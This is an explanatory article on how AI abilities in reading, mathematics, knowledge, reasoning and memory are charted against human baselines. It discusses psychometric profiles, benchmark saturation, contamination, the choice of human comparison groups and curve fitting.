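# Uneven progress across AI abilities: how reading, mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and memory are charted and compared

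## What an ability profile is and where the idea comes from

An ability profile is a set of scores for one system, with a separate score for each ability measured, such as reading, mathematics or memory. Psychologists have long drawn up such profiles for people. AI researchers now do the same for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these systems are far better at some things than at others and their abilities improve at different rates.

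At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares that result with those from ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. The best model on ClockBench in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High, gave the right time on 50.6% of the questions, while people managed about 90%. Those results come from two different models, so they show unevenness across the field, but it also appears within a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The same model passed only 30.0% of the tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues,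 2026), which test what people understand at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone in a video stops running after a bus. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 53.6%, and twenty people passed 93.1%.

The pattern also changes quickly. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a year later the best model read 66.7%. AI also advanced in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. A chart of abilities is meant to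 make sense of such changes by showing which abilities lead, which lag, and whether the lagging ones are catching up.

Guo and colleagues' results contain a small profile of this kind, since they sorted their tasks into four domains.

| Domain | GPT-6 Astra | People | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | 58.2% | 97.0% | 38.8 |
| Objects and space | 53.6% | 94.9% | 41.3 |
| Social understanding | 46.1% | 89.1% | 43.0 |
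| Abstract and contextual inference | 55.6% | 89.2% | 33.6 |

The model scored highest on time and causes, but compared with people it did best on abstract inference, because people also found those questions harder. AI abilities are hard to chart largely because a raw score depends on both the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. A profile needs some way to separate the two.

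### How psychologists chart human abilities

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Psychologists call this pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that one underlying quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, lay behind the correlations. The pattern has held up across many test batteries and populations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that a single weighted sum of the test scores, chosen to capture as much of the variation between people as possible, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of it.

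That last step is contested. The correlations are not in doubt, but they don't prove that a single thing in the head causes them. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that they would appear anyway if each test drew on a large sample of small mental processes and the samples overlapped. On that view, *g* summarises a person's scores without explaining them, much as a price index summarises prices. The same ambiguity applies to machines, where a general factor (a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among scores) may reflect a shared mechanism or merely shared training data.

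Profiles are useful because a general factor that accounts for half the variation leaves the other half unexplained. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a survey of the field's factor analyses, the statistical studies that look for such factors, and arranged the results in three levels. The general factor is at the top, a modest number of broad abilities are in the middle, and many narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for digits, are at the bottom. Psychologists later merged this scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory.

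CHC theory separates abilities that everyday talk about intelligence groups together. It treats acquired knowledge (vocabulary, general information) as one broad ability and reading and writing as another. It also separates quantitative knowledge, the mathematics a person has learned, from fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without a learned method. Finding the next term of an unfamiliar number series therefore tests fluid reasoning, even though it involves numbers, while knowing how to solve a quadratic equation is quantitative knowledge. An olympiad problem requires both, so we can't tell from a gold medal alone how much of each a system has.

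Memory also divides into separate abilities. Working memory is holding and manipulating information during a task, such as repeating a string of digits backwards. Long-term memory storage is keeping something newly learned, such as a list of word pairs studied half an hour earlier. Long-term memory retrieval is recalling stored information quickly and fluently, such as naming as many animals as possible in a minute. In most people, these abilities are close enough in level that the distinctions matter mainly to specialists. In a language model, they can differ widely. A model may recall facts about almost any country yet keep nothing from yesterday's conversation unless its developers have added a way to store it.

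### How a clinician reads a profile

Raw scores on different tests are not comparable. Eighteen words defined and eleven puzzles solved are just two numbers. Test publishers get round this by giving every test to a large sample of people, usually of the same age, and reporting each score by its position in that sample. The common convention sets the mean at 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) at 15, so that

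standard score = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample mean) ÷ sample standard deviation.

If scores follow the bell curve, a standard score of 115 is at about the 84th percentile, so about 84% of the sample scored lower. A score of 85 is at about the 16th percentile, and 130 is at about the 98th.

Suppose a child scores 118 in fluid reasoning and 82 in reading. A clinician looks at the level of each score, here about the 88th percentile and the 12th, and then checks whether the gap is larger than test error could produce and how many children have a gap that large. How common the gap is depends on how strongly the two abilities correlate. If they were unrelated, about 45 children in 1,000 would have reasoning scores at least 36 points above their reading scores. If they correlated at 0.6, only about 4 in 1,000 would. The gap is informative because human abilities usually correlate positively (the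 positive manifold), and the clinician can use scores from a large sample of other children to see how unusual it is.

AI researchers have borrowed this arithmetic. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean on a competition mathematics exam and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. On the clinician's scale, those scores would be about 130 and 85. The analogy is loose, because a clinician compares a child with the same kind of children on every test, whereas Gemini was compared with a group of experts on the mathematics exam but not on the puzzles. There is also no natural population of machines that could show whether a 45-point gap is unusual for a language model.

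### From a test score to an ability

The scores in an AI profile mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, for instance, consists of 522 tasks about images and videos, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion the task's author wrote.

Researchers usually judge whether a score is high by comparing it with a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. The choice of group matters. Safar's first baseline for ClockBench came from five people. BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, uses children, and The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that most of the leading models tested in January 2026 scored below the average three-year-old. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions,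 has a more demanding baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players in each game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring formula also divides the human's number of moves by the model's and squares the result, so a model that finishes a level in 100 moves where the person took 10 gets 1% for that level. This makes a score of 1% on ARC-AGI-3 very different from a score of 1% on a multiple-choice exam.

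A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is close to that point. Stanford HAI reports that model accuracy on it reached 93% in 2025, against 81.2% for human experts. The usual remedy is a harder test. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) presents 2,700 very difficult academic questions as an answer to saturation, and the best accuracy on them rose from under 10% to 38.3% within about a year. So a long record of progress in one ability nearly always combines results from several tests.

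Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, which lets the model score well by having seen the answers. Scale AI and its partner, the Center for AI Safety, keep some exam questions private for this reason, and Safar does the same with most of ClockBench, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

Even a fresh, uncontaminated test may not measure the ability it is said to measure. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. Guo and colleagues checked one part of this by removing the images and videos, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, so the model could not have been relying on guesses from the wording. A test can also measure something narrower than the intended ability. Stanford HAI describes a study in which researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock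 pictures. The models got better at reading familiar clock styles, but not at reading clocks in real photographs or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. A test made up of familiar clocks would have shown an improvement in clock reading without revealing these limits.

The testing set-up can affect a score as much as the questions do. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-3, with no change to the underlying model, when the testing software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it went. Which score belongs in its profile depends on whether the system being profiled is the model alone or the model together with its usual software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, excludes custom-built software from its official ranking because it thinks the test should measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers'.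 That seems right for puzzle-solving tricks written for a particular game, but less obviously right for something as general as retaining earlier reasoning.

### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

People noticed that machines have an odd mix of strengths before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that reasoning tasks people find hard took computers relatively little computation, while perception, which people manage without effort, took a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox. A recent example is BabyVision, on which toddlers outscored most of the models.

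The term "jagged frontier" came later. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) credits it to Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the paper that made it well known, Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). In their experiment, 758 management consultants did realistic work tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those who did not. On a task the researchers had chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The frontier is jagged in the sense that how hard a task felt to the consultants was not a safe guide to whether the model could do it.

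Jaggedness in this sense is relative to people. No person is equally good at everything either, and as Morris and colleagues point out, a model with the same peaks and valleys as the human average would count as smooth. A system looks jagged insofar as its pattern differs from ours. (A hypothetical race of expert mathematicians who couldn't read clocks would presumably find the models quite well-rounded.)

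If the complaint is that a model's pattern of abilities is unlike a person's, one natural response is to score the model on each ability in psychologists' standard list. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2025 using CHC theory. Morris and colleagues later proposed the jaggedness index, a single number for how uneven a profile is. They acknowledge that categories made for people may miss abilities that only machines have.

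Some researchers look for unevenness in finer detail. In November 2026, Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced 544 elementary prompts covering 20 basic capabilities, to test whether a model can answer an easy question, and slight variations of it, every time. A profile made of averages can't show this. A model that gets each easy question right nine times in ten has the same average score as one that always fails the same tenth of the questions and gets the rest right, though the two would be very different to work with.

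### Three separate questions

People who call AI progress uneven may mean any of three things: that a system is much better at some things than at others today, that some abilities are improving faster than others, or that abilities do not improve together, so a new model can improve a lot in one and not at all in another. The scores below, for three successive releases of an imaginary model, show how one of these can be true without another.

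| Case | Mathematics | Memory | Final gap | Average gain per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 85, 90 | 40, 45, 50 | 40 | 5 and 5 |
| B | 40, 60, 80 | 10, 20, 30 | 50 | 20 and 10 |
| C | 40, 60, 60 | 40, 40, 60 | 0 | 10 and 10 |

In case A the model's profile is very uneven, yet mathematics and memory improve at the same rate and at the same time. In case B mathematics improves twice as fast as memory, but the two are perfectly correlated because every release that raises one raises the other in proportion. In case C the final profile is flat and the average rates of improvement are equal, although the two abilities never improve in the same release.

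So evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the others. The olympiad medal and the misread clocks are evidence of how uneven systems were at one moment. The rise in ClockBench scores from 13.3% to 66.7% is evidence of a rate of progress, which can be compared with the rate in mathematics only if the two tests share a meaningful scale.

Whether abilities improve together is the hardest of the three to determine from the data, for a reason Krakauer gives. Spearman's correlations came from samples of people, who were not designed to improve on one another. AI models are developed in sequence, each built to beat its predecessors and often trained on much the same text. Early models are bad at nearly everything and late ones are good at nearly everything, so their scores on almost any two tests will correlate even if the two abilities are unrelated, just as the heights of two children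 correlate while both are growing.

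## Benchmark records for reading, mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and memory

The simplest way to chart AI abilities is to pick a well-known benchmark for each one, plot the best score any system has reached on it year by year, and draw a line at the human baseline. When the curve crosses the line, people tend to say that AI has matched humans in that domain. The significance of a crossing depends a good deal on whose scores set the baseline.

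### Charting scores against people

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, published the best-known chart of this kind. They argued that fixed tests wear out too quickly, and that people should keep writing new questions to catch out the latest models. Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in 2023 on the blog of the company Contextual AI and explained how they had put such different tests on one scale:

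scaled score = (model's score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

Each curve starts at −1, which represents the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and 0 represents human level. Suppose the first models got 40% on a test where people get 90%. A later model with 65% has covered half the distance and scores −0.5, and one with 95% scores +0.1. If the first models had started at 80%, a gain of only five points would have covered half the distance. The steepness of a curve therefore depends partly on how far the first result was below human level.

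Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* reuses these figures, multiplied by 100, and gives each benchmark an everyday name. It calls SQuAD, a reading test, "reading comprehension", MMLU "general knowledge tests" and GSM8K "math problem-solving". These names make the chart look like a profile of abilities, but each curve shows scores on a single test. The chart covers twelve benchmarks, none of them a memory test, and its data stop in 2023. By then, Kiela and his co-authors were calling their 2021 plot "hopelessly outdated".

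The current equivalent, in Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026, plots eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025 and expresses each year's best score as a percentage of the human score. On GPQA Diamond, for example, a model score of 93% is plotted as about 115% because human experts scored 81.2%. Models have now matched or exceeded the human score on the older tests of language and general knowledge. At the end of 2025, they were still slightly below it on software engineering and operating a computer.

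On this scale, a model that guesses at random on a four-choice test starts more than a quarter of the way to the human line, because guessing scores 25%. The maximum also depends on the human score. A perfect score becomes 123% on a test where experts get 81.2%, but only 105% on one where people get 95%, so a curve's height above the human line is a poor guide to how far models have surpassed people.

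### Reading

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, set the pattern for reading tests in 2016. The system gets a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question, and must pick out the shortest stretch of text that answers it. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score in January 2018. A second version added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, to test whether systems abstain when they should, and models passed people on that as well. SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks from 2019, was meant to stay difficult for longer, but Kiela and colleagues reported that models were already at the top of its leaderboard by April 2021.

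Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the human scores on these tests were produced. For SQuAD, online workers were paid $9 an hour and had about 24 seconds per question. The human score came from comparing one worker's answer with the other workers' answers, so two people who understood the paragraph equally well could count as disagreeing if they highlighted slightly different words. The best systems beat the human score by 8.3 points in exact matches, and some of that lead may come from skill at predicting which words a worker would highlight.

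On SuperGLUE, most of the human scores come from 100 questions per task, while models answered the full test. People scored 89.0% on its yes-or-no reading questions, compared with 92.4% for the best model that Declerck and colleagues list. With only 100 questions, the human figure has a standard error of about three points, so the true human score could easily be higher than the model's. Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true", so a careful reader would be marked wrong.

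The models' scores reflected a real but fragile skill. The models could answer questions about short passages about as well as a hurried online worker, but adding one irrelevant sentence to a passage could make a system answer incorrectly. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, models that scored above 90% on the standard questions scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of questions, which people had written to fool them.

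Newer reading tests use documents far longer than a Wikipedia paragraph. On LongBench v2, an expert-level test of long texts, the best model scored 57.7% and human experts 53.7%, but Stanford HAI notes that the experts had a 15-minute limit. Early in 2026 the leading model answered 68.3% of questions correctly on CorpFin, which uses credit agreements that can exceed 200 pages. On CaseLaw, a test built from recent court decisions, the best score was 73.4%, and models tended to rely on their general knowledge even when told to use the documents provided. SQuAD could hardly detect this kind of reading failure, since its answers were always a few words copied from the paragraph.

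Developers seem to have lost interest in testing short-passage reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September 2026, gives scores on dozens of tests, none of them a general test of reading comprehension. The closest are tests of finding items in very long texts, which belong under memory. Models released since early 2026 probably read long documents better than the figures above suggest, but there is less current benchmark data on reading than there was five years ago.

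### Mathematics

In 2023, mathematics looked like a weak spot for AI. Declerck and colleagues set aside MathQA, a collection of mathematical word problems, because the best system scored 54.2%, far below the human score of 87%. Few domains have changed position as much since then.

Two benchmarks from 2021 defined the early record in mathematics. GSM8K contains school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and MATH contains problems from secondary-school competitions. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MATH, tested a few people on it. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Models passed the gold medallist's score in 2024.

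Competitions test models on problems nobody has seen beforehand. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 points, a silver-medal score, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the systems took days to solve them. The gold-medal system of 2025 worked in ordinary language and solved five of the six problems within the contest's 4.5 hours. The top accuracy on MathArena, which tests models on new contests soon after they take place, had reached 97% by December 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

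Most of those contests require a numerical answer. Writing a proof was harder, and models differed much more at it. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems that require full proofs, a system called Aletheia scored 91.9%, while GPT-5.1 scored 7.1%. A chart of mathematical ability based only on final answers at the end of 2025 would not have shown most of that difference.

FrontierMath was designed to remain difficult as models improved. Its problems are original, and even experienced mathematicians may need hours or days to solve one. On Tier 4, the hardest set, the best score rose from near zero in 2024 to 31.3% at the end of 2025. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. OpenAI's figure is for a second version of the set, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2025 score, but no plausible revision would account for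 so large a jump. The software company Vellum points out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That is a fair reason for caution about small leads over Anthropic, but it doesn't explain the high score of Anthropic's own model.

Beyond benchmarks, progress in mathematics can also be measured on open problems. These have no answer key, so a new result is compared with the best that mathematicians have proved so far. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. The model also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years.

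Computer-checked proofs add another kind of evidence. Whoever writes the proof must state every step in a formal language, and a program accepts it only if each step follows from the earlier ones. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. People had already proved the theorem, so the achievement was to fill in an enormous amount of detail without a mistake. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis later the same month was both new and checkable. The best AI work in mathematics now exceeds the most demanding human baseline available, although a mathematician and a model produced that work together, and a benchmark score comes from the model alone.

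### Knowledge

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, became the standard knowledge test after 2020. Its four-choice questions cover dozens of subjects, from history to professional law. Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* describes many of the questions as requiring the test-taker to recall facts, apply definitions or reason lightly. Hendrycks and colleagues, who also created this test, found that online workers scored 34.5% and estimated that experts would score 89.8% in their own fields. GPT-3 already scored higher than the online workers when the test appeared. Google's Gemini Ultra slightly exceeded the expert estimate in December 2023.

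By then MMLU barely separated the leading models. MMLU-Pro, from 2024, offers ten answer options instead of four and puts more weight on reasoning. Two OpenAI models that had been one point apart on MMLU were nine points apart on the new test, according to Stanford HAI. By early 2026 MMLU-Pro had the same problem, with the top 15 models all scoring above 87% and only about four points between first and fifteenth.

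Scores have also neared the maximum on GPQA Diamond, a more advanced test whose questions are meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to beat the expert validators, scoring 87.7%. In September 2026, the six models in OpenAI's launch table scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. Differences that small could come from a few disputed questions.

Humanity's Last Exam still distinguishes between models. The record was 38.3% at the end of 2025, and in June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0%, the trade publication R&D World (2026) reports. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, according to IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*, a Chinese news report on the launch. OpenAI gives the same figure for GPT-6 Astra "with tools", so the 74.2% is presumably with tools too.

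Tools such as web search change what the exam measures, because a model can look up answers it could not produce on its own. In June, Mythos 5 led GPT-5.5 by 17.6 points without tools and by 12.3 points with them. Mythos 5 also scored 2.2 points above its predecessor, Mythos Preview, without tools, but 0.2 points below it with them. A chart that mixes scores with and without tools can hide a small gain in knowledge.

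Refusals also make scores harder to compare. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026). Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. If Mythos 5 had refused 9% of the questions at random, its score would have dropped from 59.0% to about 54%. Safeguards, rather than a difference in knowledge, could therefore explain most of the gap between the two scores. However, different organisations ran the two tests, and their set-ups may have differed.

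All of these tests give credit for right answers, but most do not penalise confident wrong ones. OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 to examine this directly. Its short factual questions each have one correct answer, and graders mark every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Suppose one model gets 60 questions in 100 right and doesn't attempt the rest, while another gets 60 right and makes up answers to the other 40. Both have the same accuracy, but the second is of little use to someone who can't check its answers. The separate count of incorrect answers shows the difference between them.

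Progress in reducing made-up answers is harder to track than progress in accuracy. Stanford HAI reports that confident errors were still common on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2026. OpenAI reports that the hallucination rate on its internal test fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but that test concerns misleading statements about the model's own capabilities. A model could improve on it and still invent facts about other subjects, such as the date of a battle.

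### Reasoning

Tests of reasoning vary more than tests of the other abilities. Charts adapted from Kiela and colleagues use BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on which earlier models had done worse than people. The ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet began in 2019, is narrower. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules are unfamiliar and require almost no outside knowledge, so the tasks come close to what psychologists call fluid reasoning.

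The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, until an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 using a very large amount of computation. ARC-AGI-2 replaced it in 2025 with similar puzzles that have harder rules. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on the new version. GPT-6 Astra now scores 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second, and several rivals are within a few points.

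ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with video games. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored only 30.2% on it in July 2026 but was still well ahead of other models. Two months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserves a model's earlier reasoning, the same kind that had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7%. The software mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its history preserved, the model scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning, far more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard software. So a large part of what looked like a gap in reasoning was a gap in memory. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

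To compare the model with people, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of moves among the players who finished it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard to beat than the second-best of ten players, which The Decoder gave as the basis of the official score. The result is still impressive, and it surprised the test's creators, who had expected even successful models to keep needing much more trial and error than humans.

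ARC Prize doesn't treat the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Other tests support that caution. GPT-6 Astra would appear at human level on a reasoning curve drawn from ARC-AGI-3, but more than 30 points below human level on one drawn from the abstract inference tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, though part of that shortfall may be due to perception.

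The wording of a planning problem can strongly affect whether an AI system solves it. PlanBench tests whether a system can produce a complete sequence of steps, such as the moves needed to stack blocks in a given order. In 2025 GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 block-stacking problems in their normal form and 12 when researchers scrambled the descriptions to disguise the type of problem. LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 28 in both forms. The scrambled problems have the same solutions, so a system that reasoned only from the stated rules would have done equally well on both. GPT-5 is now an old model, and its successors may be less sensitive to wording.

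### Memory

Neither Our World in Data's chart nor Stanford HAI's has a curve for memory. The closest thing to an established record is for the context window, the text and other input a model can take into account at one time. Stanford HAI reports that context windows have grown by almost 30 times a year since mid-2023. The current flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic both accept about a million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), enough for several books.

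A model may accept a long text without being able to use it. Developers measure recall with tests such as MRCR, in which the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one of several nearly identical requests hidden in a very long conversation. With eight such requests and between 512,000 and a million tokens of text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. At half that length, GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes.

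These figures have no human baseline, and it is hard to say what a fair one would be. A person who read several novels' worth of conversation once would score very badly, while a person with a search function would score almost perfectly. The test also requires little beyond finding the right passage. In 2025, research described by Stanford HAI found that models could handle simple look-ups but struggled to collect several matching items or apply a condition across a long document. Another study tried to separate how well models used a long text from what they already knew. After this adjustment, a model that had ranked seventh on the raw scores came first.

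Long-term memory storage, such as remembering something until next week, is a different ability. A language model's stored knowledge is fixed when training ends. For GPT-6 Astra, that knowledge stops at April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Anything more recent has to be supplied in the context window, which fills up and does not last beyond the session. Because of this limitation of language models, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage in 2025.

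Developers have mostly worked around the problem with notes. In long programming sessions, earlier OpenAI models summarized their history each time the context window filled, and lost details as a result. GPT-6 Astra has an experimental feature that lets it keep running notes and search its earlier windows. The newsletter Natural 20 relays a claim by Anthropic that a permanent set of files improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This result comes from one game, tested by the company selling the model, but it suggests that models can get better at writing and using notes without any change in how they store information.

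Continual learning would go further, because the model itself would change with experience, as a person's brain does, and would add new abilities while keeping its old ones. The benchmarks above do not test for this. Video-MMMU comes a little closer, with questions given before and after the test-taker watches an educational video. Human experts gained 33.1 points. The best model on this measure, GPT-4o, gained 15.6, and about a third of the models did worse afterwards. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and they only had to retain the lesson for one session.

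### Who the humans are

The human line on a single chart represents people who have little in common, though it looks like one level of ability.

| Benchmark | Who set the human line | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions in SuperGLUE | Majority vote of five online workers, 100 questions | 89.0% | 92.4% (by 2023) |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert validators | 81.2% | 96.0% (September 2026) |
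| MMMU, college questions with diagrams | Best human expert | 88.6% | 88.2% (February 2026) |
| LongBench v2 | Experts with a 15-minute limit | 53.7% | 57.7% (2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Median member of the public who finished the level | Median number of moves | Fewer moves on 96% of levels (September 2026) |

Who sets the human line matters most when somebody uses the chart to rank abilities. Models passed the line in reading in January 2018 and in general knowledge in December 2023, but most of that lag of nearly six years disappears if the same sort of people set both lines. The reading line came from online workers in a hurry, while the knowledge line was an estimate for experts in dozens of fields. Models were already ahead of online workers in knowledge in 2020, the year the knowledge test came out.

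Pay and effort also affect human scores. Declerck and colleagues found that human test-takers on one SuperGLUE task were paid $3.60 an hour, and suggest this as one reason models beat them by so much. When test-takers have little reason to concentrate, the human baseline is low, and readers can't tell this from the chart.

### Harder tests and leaked questions

New benchmarks used to take longer to saturate. *Dynatask* (2022) reports that older benchmarks in image and speech recognition took several years, while SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE took about a year. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30.2% to 99.9% in about two months.

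Replacing one benchmark with a harder one breaks the curve on a chart. At the end of 2024, the leading models scored around 90% on MMLU and under 10% on Humanity's Last Exam. A chart labelled "knowledge" that switched from one to the other would show a drop of about 80 points, even though no model had changed. Plotting the two tests as separate curves avoids the drop, but a low starting score on a new test still mostly reflects how its questions were chosen, because test designers pick ones that current models get wrong. The apparent gap between abilities at any moment therefore depends on which of them most recently received a new test.

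Combined indexes have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages many benchmarks, when OpenAI launched it. It now scores 57, presumably because the index uses harder tests. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking of 74 models with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but comparing that score with any model's score from the summer would be a mistake.

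Contamination distorts the comparison further, since it affects some abilities much more than others. Mathematics and programming have huge public archives of old problems with worked solutions, which models may have trained on. Contamination is harder to define for knowledge, because models are supposed to learn the facts in training but not the exam questions. SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, which nearly every language model has trained on, so a model may be able to answer without the paragraph. The ARC-AGI tests keep some tasks private to guard against contamination. A proof of an open problem is the safest evidence, because there was no existing solution to train on.

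An example from computer security shows how large the effect might be. OpenAI worried that its models had already been exposed to the software flaws in ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so it built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. Still, GPT-6 Astra led by about 20 points on the old version and scored about seven times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the new one.

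Error rates in the questions also vary between domains. Stanford HAI reports that a review of nine benchmarks found invalid questions at rates from 2% in MMLU's mathematics section to 42% in GSM8K. The 42% is hard to believe as a rate for the whole test, because models agree with the official answers more than 90% of the time. The chart behind it is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real errors among the 50 most suspicious items. If it means that here, the figure mainly reflects how well the researchers' method finds bad questions, rather than how many there are.

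### Where the curves level off

A curve that flattens near the top might do so because models have stopped improving or because the test has run out of questions they can still get wrong. Krakauer tried to estimate where the levelling off happens. For each of five benchmarks he took the running record, meaning the best score any model had reached by each date, and fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves to it. One of these, the logistic curve, has the form

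score at time t = A + (L − A) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where A is the level before the rise, L is the ceiling, k sets how steep the rise is, and t₀ is the date at which the score climbs fastest. The other, the Gompertz curve, approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves the floor. To choose between the shapes he used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges a penalty for each extra quantity the curve has to estimate. Lower values are better.

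| Benchmark | Points in the record | Best fit | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | Straight line | None |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | None |

A ceiling a little below 100% is reasonable in principle, because even a model that answers every question correctly loses marks where the answer key is wrong. But the estimates rest on very little data. For MMLU, the logistic curve has four adjustable quantities fitted to only seven points. It beats a straight line by 1.1 on the criterion (25.9 against 27.0), and statisticians usually treat a difference below 2 as too small to matter. The estimated HumanEval ceiling of 104% is impossible, and the straight lines for GSM8K and MATH would also pass 100% if they continued.

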